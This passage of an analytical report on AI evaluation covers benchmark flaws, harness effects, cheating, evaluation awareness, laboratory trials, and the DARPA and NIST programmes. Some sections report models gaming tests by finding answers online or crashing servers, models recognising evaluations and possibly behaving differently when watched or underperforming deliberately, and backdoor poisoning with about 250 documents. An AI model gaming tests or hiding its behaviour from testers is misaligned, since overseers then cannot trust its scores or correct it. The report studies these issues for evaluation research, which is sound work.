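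They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair, and in 26 the tests checked for something that wasn't in the description. The other seven had various faults. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

Such faults make models look worse than they are. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% might therefore have been close to perfect on the other tasks. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed.

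Contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so at least part of the benchmark was in their training data. OpenAI did not report how often this happened.

The same task can have a faulty test and an answer that the model has memorised. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The faulty test penalised models that had not seen the answer, which gave GPT-5.2 an advantage. A company with private code should expect less help from memory, so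 the contaminated part of the score overstates how well the model would perform on that code.

Three experts had checked each candidate task before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, but their review didn't prevent these problems. In its audit, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Keeping tasks private, as CAISI does with PortBench, reduces contamination but doesn't repair faulty tasks.

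### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, passes on its answers and controls what it can remember. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The best scores, published on the same day, were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of a full run at each level of reasoning effort:

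| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

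Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than in its best result with the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

The Standard score therefore understates what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. But the 99.9% would overstate the performance a customer gets if their software discards the hidden reasoning. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for estimating the best a model can do. A buyer would learn more from a test that uses their own set-up.

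Many news reports mixed results from the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended on the set-up, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

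The games do not resemble ordinary work under either harness. ARC Prize had recorded how many actions about 500 members of the public needed, and Astra used fewer than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra learns the rules of a new game quickly. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize accepts that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

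### How should testers count cheating?

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, describe evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works. They searched CAISI's old transcripts with an AI tool. Some models had found answers online, and others had crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the specific weakness the task called for. On one cyber benchmark, at least 4.8% of the transcripts contained a success that came from cheating. On two other benchmarks, the rate was 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating they found. The true rates could be higher, because the search could have missed cases.

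Cheating that goes unnoticed makes a model look more able than it is. When testers do notice, they have to decide how to score it. In June 2026 METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
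| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving two honestly, failing three and cheating on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the tester discards those attempts. Near the limit of a model's ability, a difference that large can greatly change the estimated horizon.

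METR's suite also has only five tasks, out of 228, that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do without cheating, while counting it as failure may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the attempts can also bias the results, since a model may cheat more on the tasks it finds hardest. For someone deciding whether to use the model, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure is the most sensible, because a customer who orders working software and receives a program that merely fools the tests has not got what they paid for.

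METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example of each kind, the model would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

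This result shows that models could recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they notice without being asked or whether they then behave differently. To find out, researchers can give a model two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work, and compare what it does.

A test can overstate or understate a model's performance in use, depending on what it measures. If a model behaves better when there are signs that it is being watched, a safety test overstates how well it will behave in use. A test of a dangerous skill understates the model's ability if the model deliberately does badly on it.

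METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment but did not report how often. METR found it partly reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A later model with less visible misbehaviour could worry METR more, because testers might not be able to tell whether it had learned to behave well or to avoid detection.

### From written answers to laboratory work

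A model can also do well on a written test of a skill without helping anyone much in practice. In the UK institute's study of protocol writing, a frontier model multiplied beginners' odds of success by 4.7. A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

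Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. A standard calculation gives an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3. Access to a model might therefore have cut a novice's odds of finishing to about a fifth, made no difference or tripled them.

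The trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The interval makes an effect as large as 4.7 unlikely for the full sequence, so the written test probably overstated how much the models of the time helped novices in a laboratory. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and people. The trial may also understate what current models can do, because it used models from mid-2025. A government that wants to know whether current models help novices would need to run a new trial, and newer models would probably be available by the time it finished.

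### DARPA's attempt at a guarantee

DARPA hopes to replace some of this trial and error with mathematics. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for research proposals, describes existing tests as ad hoc and without a rigorous theory. The programme, known as AIQ, tests the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system will and won't be able to do. It works at three levels:

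| Level | What researchers must predict | How DARPA planned to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on problems close to those already tested | Hold some problems back and predict the results to within 5% of the test value |
| Classes of problems | Results across a type of problem, such as one that combines several skills | Compare predicted responses with actual ones |
| Natural classes | Which model design suits a class of problems | Choose the best model for a class, such as Llama or Phi-2 for logical reasoning |

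DARPA split the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first derive mathematical results about how a model's performance carries over to new problems. Teams in the second, which specialise in evaluation, check those results on real models. No organisation can work in both areas, so no team checks its own results. The plan has two 18-month phases. If work began on January 15, 2025, the start date DARPA gave for budgeting, the first phase would have ended in July 2026 and the second would end in January 2028.

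One of the methods DARPA suggested uses Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *y*|

Here *x* and *y* are two inputs, *f* is the model's score for an answer and *L* is a fixed number. Suppose a model answers *x* correctly, and its score is a margin *m* above the point at which its answer would change. Its answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for any input closer to *x* than *m*/*L*, so inputs within that distance need no further testing.

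But *L* can be very large. In the earlier example of the altered panda picture, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 could shift the score by 10, so *L* is 1,000 if distance means the largest change to any pixel. A margin of 2 would then guarantee the answer only for changes smaller than 0.002 per pixel, which wouldn't cover a photograph of the panda taken from the other side.

DARPA also wants to explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and argues that poor scoring rules create this impression. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model scores only if it gets every step right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 95%, its success on the whole problem goes from 11% to 35% to 60%. A tester who recorded only complete solutions would see a sudden jump, which they could have predicted by recording each step.

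The 5% target would be useful for choosing between models but is too loose for critical work. If researchers predicted 99% success, their prediction would still meet the target if the true rate were as low as 94.3%, which means nearly six times as many failures as they expected. Predicting results on held-back problems also isn't the same as predicting performance in use. DARPA complains that testers give AI quizzes designed for people, and that even a simple rewording might change the answers.

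According to the web page for DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme, DARPA will work with NIST so that people can predict how AI systems will perform where the stakes are high. The page lists no results, and DARPA's 2026 plan, AI Forge, still lists predictive evaluation as a research need.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

NIST has the more modest aim of getting evaluators to state exactly what their scores mean. Its AI 800-3 report of February 2026, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that are often confused when results are given as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

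The two have different margins of error. Suppose a model answers *n* questions *m* times each. If *B* is how much its chance of success varies between questions, and *W* is how much its results vary when it repeats the same question, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(*W*/*nm*)

generalised accuracy: √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nm*)

Suppose two models each score 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions, with five attempts at each. The first always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20. Repeating the test would never change its score, so its margin of error on this benchmark is zero. But another 100 questions might include more of the kind it can't do, so its margin on similar questions is about 8 points either way. The second model has an 80% chance of solving every question, and its margin is about 3.5 points both on this benchmark and on similar questions.

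The first model may still be more useful than the second, like the earlier agent whose errors clustered on one unfamiliar website. NIST found a mild version of this difference in 22 models, which averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results on the table problems varied more from question to question but less across repeated attempts at the same question.

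NIST recommends a method that estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties together, as CAISI does when it compares countries. The method requires more assumptions than a simple average but often gives a narrower margin of error. It also showed that the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from models' answers. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that grades the difficulty of tasks by the experience a person would need.

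A companion draft, AI 800-2, takes evaluators through choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on average accuracy. It draws on tests of 14 models, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. The researchers' measure of reliability combined consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, and whether a model could predict its own failures. They used only a few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. They also found that wrong answer keys distort reliability measures more than accuracy,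 because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

Other NIST projects come closer to real use. Its ARIA programme adds field tests with human users to ordinary model tests and deliberate attacks, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for building a set of tests around an organisation's own goals. This should make the results more relevant to that organisation but harder to compare with anyone else's.

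### What the government institutes agreed

The international network of testing institutes represents nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls a preliminary consensus.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the practices that members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They should check for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each test separately. They should also test under realistic conditions, consider different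 languages and cultures, report the uncertainty in their results, and make headline findings clear to non-specialists.

Members left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the ability could cause harm?
- What should evaluators with little time or money test first?
- How much should they publish when details could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
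- How should they test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

The last question matters most for predicting performance in use, because people use models as part of larger systems. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the surrounding software can change what a model does. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how members returned to three of the questions in July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about what to publish. France's wrote about priorities and advised working out first which results would change a decision.

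The network also finished its first guidance document that month. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. It warns that automation can lead them to measure whatever is easy to score by machine. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, test agents or study whether AI helps people do a task. The guidance can improve the quality of a score, but judging what that score implies for real work requires other evidence.

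### What evidence would show that a test predicts use?

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, first separates claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is a directly measurable outcome, such as the share of letters a model sends to the right department. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning ability. Claims about constructs need more evidence, because evaluators must also show that the test measures the quality.

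A benefits office could fairly easily check whether a benchmark predicts how well models sort its letters. It would first record ten models' benchmark scores and a forecast of how many letters each will send to the wrong place. Each model would then sort the same 1,000 real letters in the software the office intends to use, and staff would check the results. If the benchmark is predictive, models with higher scores should make fewer mistakes, and each model's number of mistakes should be close to the forecast.

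Newer models are better at most things, so scores on almost any benchmark will rise along with performance at sorting letters. The office could therefore mistake even a chess benchmark for a good predictor of sorting performance. The evidence would be more convincing if a benchmark separated good sorters from bad ones among models released at about the same time, or predicted sorting performance better than the release date alone.

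Staff should also record how serious each mistake is, because sending an urgent appeal to the wrong department does more harm than misplacing a change of address. They would need to repeat the check when the model, the software or the kind of letter changes. If the benchmark ranks the models correctly but does not accurately predict how many mistakes they will make, the office can use it to choose a model but not to decide how many letters staff still need to check.

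## How do assessments shape research programmes and budgets?

When an assessor finds a weakness in AI, a research agency can pay someone to fix it. DARPA did this with AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion that it announced in September 2018, and again with AI Forge, a much smaller programme that it launched with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI in June 2026. The weaknesses were real in both cases, but the assessments mostly affected which problems researchers worked on. They explain much less about why the programmes existed or how much money they got.

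### AI Next: from four faults to $2 billion

In its announcement, DARPA (2018) listed four faults of statistical learning, the second of its three waves of AI. Peter Highnam's slides from the following month, Highnam (2018), show that the agency had work planned or under way on each:

| Stated fault | DARPA's response |
|---|---|
| Needs large amounts of good training data | Methods that learn from less data |
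| Does not adapt to changing conditions | Machines that keep learning; common-sense reasoning |
| Offers few guarantees of performance | Theory of robustness; a programme called Assured Autonomy |
| Cannot explain its results | A programme called Explainable AI |

In 2019 Highnam said DARPA would make existing statistical systems more robust, apply them aggressively to new jobs and develop the third wave, according to DSIAC. The first and last aims follow from the list of faults, but the second met a different need, the Pentagon's wish for faster administration. DARPA hoped AI could help vet people for security clearances within a week and approve software for military use within a day.

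DARPA's $2 billion covered "new and existing programs", and the agency did not separate the two, so we can't tell from the total how much spending changed because of the diagnosis. DARPA was already running more than 20 programmes to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it. The agency requested a budget of $3.4 billion for 2019, according to Highnam's slides. If it spread the $2 billion evenly over five years, each year's share would be about 12% of that budget. If three-quarters of the money would have gone to the same programmes anyway, the campaign added only about 3% of that budget each year.

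DARPA had announced even the campaign's fast grants, called AI Exploration, in July 2018, two months before the campaign itself. Researchers could start work within three months of a call and had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible.

### What Explainable AI found

DARPA requested proposals for its Explainable AI programme in August 2016, two years before AI Next. The programme began in 2017 and ran for four years. It aimed to help people who can't tell when to overrule a machine's recommendation because it comes without a reason. Highnam's slides gave an example of the kind of answer DARPA wanted: "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender."

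Research teams built models that were easier to explain and displays to present the explanations. Some worked on analysing images and other data, and others on simulated autonomous systems. They then ran experiments with more than 12,000 people, most recruited online. A typical experiment compared people who saw only the system's answers with people who also saw explanations. Researchers examined whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did the task better and trusted the system when it deserved trust.

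Gunning, Vorm and colleagues summarised the programme's results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021). Users preferred systems that provided explanations. Explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the system was wrong. Reading a complicated explanation could slow users down.

That last result matters because people can like an explanation without benefiting from it. Suppose a system sorts 100 vehicles into tanks and trucks and gets 90 right. An analyst who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. If explanations help her overrule six of the ten errors but also lead her to overrule two correct answers, she gets 94. If they only reassure her, she may be happier with the system but still get 90.

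The retrospective concluded that no universal solution existed, because different users need different explanations. A programmer looking for a fault needs more technical detail than a soldier with ten seconds to decide. The user studies did not establish whether the explanations accurately reflected how the model worked. AI Forge is now asking researchers to check this.

### What GARD found

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) is a better example of a campaign leading to a new programme. DARPA announced it in February 2019, five months after AI Next. By then, researchers had proposed many defences against attacks like the one in the panda example, but most worked only against the attack they were designed to stop.

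GARD's teams therefore had to test defences against attackers who knew about them. Such an attacker studies the defence, finds the step it depends on and designs a new attack to defeat that step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed the need for such tests by getting past all 13 defences they tried, each recently published at a leading conference.

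The most lasting product of DARPA's GARD programme was a set of testing tools. One tool, Armory, is software that lets researchers run the same attacks against different defences under the same conditions. Another is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. The patches matter to an army because an enemy can put a sticker on a vehicle much more easily than it can alter the pixels inside a camera. In 2024 DARPA handed the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

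GARD did not produce the general guarantee its name suggests. Researchers can prove some guarantees, but these cover only small changes. In a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning label has at least a probability *p* of coming up on any one noisy copy, and *p* is above one-half, no alteration smaller than *R* can change the result:

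*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Changing every value by just under 0.0017, on a scale from 0 to 1, uses up the proof's whole allowance. That is a fainter change than the one that made a classifier mistake the panda for a gibbon. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value under it by 0.5 has a size of about 43, nearly 70 times the allowance. The proof is sound, but it doesn't protect a vehicle-recognition system from a sticker. DARPA has since resumed the search for guarantees with AI Quantified.

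### AI Forge: from an order to a list of problems

AI Forge grew out of America's AI Action Plan, in which the White House told DARPA in July 2025 to lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The plan also asked agencies to prioritise these subjects in the next national research strategy and to organise an event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

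In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting June report set out 15 challenges, five in each of three areas. DARPA says the report also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

The interpretability challenges include judging scientific work done by AI systems that know more than any available expert. The control thrust covers how to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. On resistance to attack, the report calls for models that withstand corrupted training data, defences against attackers that learn from each attempt, and groups of agents that keep working when an enemy has taken over some members. It also calls for ways to protect models that keep learning in use, and to measure security well enough for an official to certify a system.

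Some challenges clearly reflect research findings. The report warns that a very small and constant number of manipulated files can plant a hidden fault in a model. This matches an October 2025 study in which AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Before this result, a planner could have assumed an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the data, which would become impractical as the data grew.

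Other challenges depend on a choice that research can't settle. The report, for example, "takes the position" that the military benefits of models that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks. An agency that weighed those risks differently might have first asked whether armed forces should use such models.

### The money and the first awards

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, planned for projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first funding round capped projects at $1.5 million, including staff and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Universities list their computing needs separately, so the cap doesn't have to cover the cost of running frontier models.

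Each university can submit one five-page proposal per round. A governing council picks the best proposals for a pitch day and then chooses the winners, while Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts. Winners are expected to share their results under licences that let anyone use them. The focus on universities is unusual for DARPA, with 67% of its funding going to industry and 17% to universities, according to Highnam's 2018 slides.

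A Department of War release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists $40 million for AI Forge without giving a period. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the $1.5 million ceiling. The $40 million is one-fiftieth of the AI Next figure, though AI Next's total included many programmes that already existed.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and the first round had closed by late August. DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any awards by late November 2026. AI Forge therefore has no results to judge, though this isn't a long delay for a programme less than six months old.

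DARPA promised to review the challenges every six months, and it has already revised them. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second round. The new area, AI assurance, mostly regroups topics from the June report. Its two challenges cover checking AI-made science and the evidence needed to trust a system on a mission. A more substantial change is a separate challenge on AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, had already picked out recursive self-improvement as the highlight of two new models in his 2026 talk, so an official's view of recent AI progress may well have affected what DARPA would fund.

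### Does the market neglect reliability?

The economic case for AI Forge is that some research the country needs brings no immediate profit, so companies underfund it. DARPA argues that national security requires AI that can work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise, connect safely to old equipment and pass strict certification.

Suppose, for example, that a new method for tracing an agent's mistakes would cost $20 million to develop. It would be worth $12 million to the company that developed it, $10 million to rivals who copied it and $15 million to the armed forces. The total benefit would be $37 million, but no company would pay $20 million to gain $12 million. A government grant would get the method developed, and free licences would let everyone use it. DARPA calls this kind of research "pre-competitive".

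The argument is strongest for needs that few private customers share. Hardly any company has to connect an agent to a 30-year-old weapons system, so a developer would earn little by making that safe. The argument is weaker for reliability in general, because banks also want agents that resist hidden instructions and don't lose money, so developers have a good reason to invest in it. In CAISI's tests, closed American models withstood tailored attacks that used hidden instructions longer than GLM-5.2 did, which suggests that American companies have put some effort into the problem.

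DARPA's report gives no figures for what companies spend on these subjects or what the right amount would be. Such figures would be hard to collect, partly because companies don't publish them. Without them, the claim that these subjects are underfunded is a plausible economic argument, not a finding. DARPA presents the programme's broader aim more carefully, as a hypothesis that shared research will help industry and government adopt AI faster.

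DARPA also funds other approaches to making AI more reliable. Its CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, on the grounds that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. AI Forge mostly starts with the companies' existing general-purpose models and works on making them safe enough to use.

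### The companies' part in the list

The eight companies had a large role in AI Forge. Marge's letter to researchers, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026), describes the report as "developed in collaboration with" them. The report doesn't name them. DARPA also told universities that experts from frontier AI companies might see their responses once the companies joined the programme's forum.

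Companies that help choose the research for DARPA's AI Forge stand to gain from a list that suits them, because universities would do research that the companies could then use for free. DARPA's web page also tells companies that by taking part they could help shape "the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If the Pentagon later required suppliers to pass tests that came out of AI Forge, these companies would have an advantage over other suppliers.

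Requiring consensus can also keep awkward subjects off a list without anyone lying. If eight competitors and 15 agencies must all accept the list, one strong objection may be enough to drop an item. No evidence has emerged that this happened in January, but DARPA has not published the proposals it rejected, so outsiders can't check.

The agencies have good reasons for consulting the companies anyway. Only the developers know how their unreleased models fail, and a university that worked on an older model might spend a year on a fault that no longer exists. The companies can also warn DARPA against paying for work that the companies are already doing. A fix that requires changing the model itself is useless unless the model's developer adopts it. According to DARPA, Marge argued at the launch that research needing both huge computing resources and long, mission-driven work is hard to do in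 a company or a university alone. NSF welcomed the chance to connect the companies' progress with university talent and with problems that intelligence agencies had identified.

These arguments strongly support asking companies what goes wrong, but offer weaker support for letting them help decide which problems public money should fix. DARPA could keep most of the benefit of asking them while publishing the companies' names and showing which challenges they proposed and which came from the agencies.

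AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million (about $36 million), close to the figure for AI Forge. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supported it from the start, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. The institute published its own research agenda, and by February it had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

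AISI accepts companies' money for an agenda it published itself, while DARPA uses their advice to decide what to fund. AISI's arrangement makes it easier to see who chose the questions. The companies still have influence, though, because the people running a fund have a reason to avoid offending donors if they want more money next year.

### Did the assessments set the priorities or justify them?

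The White House chose AI Forge's three research areas and three agencies in July 2025, six months before the workshop that assessed the problems, so the workshop can't have led to those choices. It could still turn the three broad subjects into 15 specific problems, and the poisoning research shows that evidence mattered at that stage.

Earlier assessments may have influenced the Action Plan itself. By 2025 DARPA had complained for years that AI systems couldn't explain themselves, and the JASON panel had made a similar point about neural networks. The plan repeats these concerns, perhaps because it drew on the assessments, or perhaps only because the problems were well known.

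The White House has also become more involved with one of the partners, CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a Commerce Department official as saying that, about six months before October 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked two White House officials to help manage CAISI. One of them was Michael Kratsios, a co-author of the Action Plan. CAISI is therefore a poor choice to judge independently whether the plan picked the right subjects, although his role doesn't show that he changed the list of challenges.

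DARPA developed its diagnosis of AI's limits alongside the spending that became part of AI Next. It asked for Explainable AI proposals in August 2016, before JASON reported and before John Launchbury gave his account of the three waves of AI. The AI Next campaign later included this programme. GARD is a clearer case of evidence leading to funding, because the attacks that prompted it came from published research that anyone could repeat.

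Rivalry with China probably affected the size and timing of AI Next. In July 2017 China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and DARPA announced its $2 billion programme 14 months later. DARPA's announcement doesn't mention China, so the connection is a guess. Rivalry would explain a large, round sum better than a list of technical faults does, but it would not explain why DARPA chose to study explanations. The faults are a better reason for that choice.

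An official citation of an assessment doesn't prove that the assessment influenced the programme. DARPA's 2022 call for research on combining learned and rule-based systems cites a 2016 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which stressed that people must be able to trust autonomous systems. The report might have persuaded someone to start the programme, or an official who had already decided to start it might have looked for a respectable source to cite. The same doubt applies to ALPAC, whose sponsors were losing faith in machine translation before they asked for a review.

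A research agency also gains from finding a gap, because a gap is a reason to fund the agency. DARPA would have had little to announce in 2018 if it had concluded that companies would soon fix statistical learning without help. It is therefore worth checking whether people who wouldn't receive the money have found the same thing. There is such support for the technical weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that no technique could ensure the reliability that critical uses require, and AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. There is no comparable support for the claim that companies spend too little on these problems.

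Some evidence suggests that DARPA's diagnoses follow the facts and not just its interests. In 2018 it complained that AI needed too much carefully prepared data. That complaint is missing from the AI Forge challenges, which deal instead with agents, poisoned data and AI that does research. But this was an easy test, because companies had largely overcome the data problem by training models to predict text, and the complaint would no longer have persuaded anyone. A harder test would come if companies also solved a problem on the current list, such as tracing an agent's mistakes, while DARPA still had projects under way to solve it.
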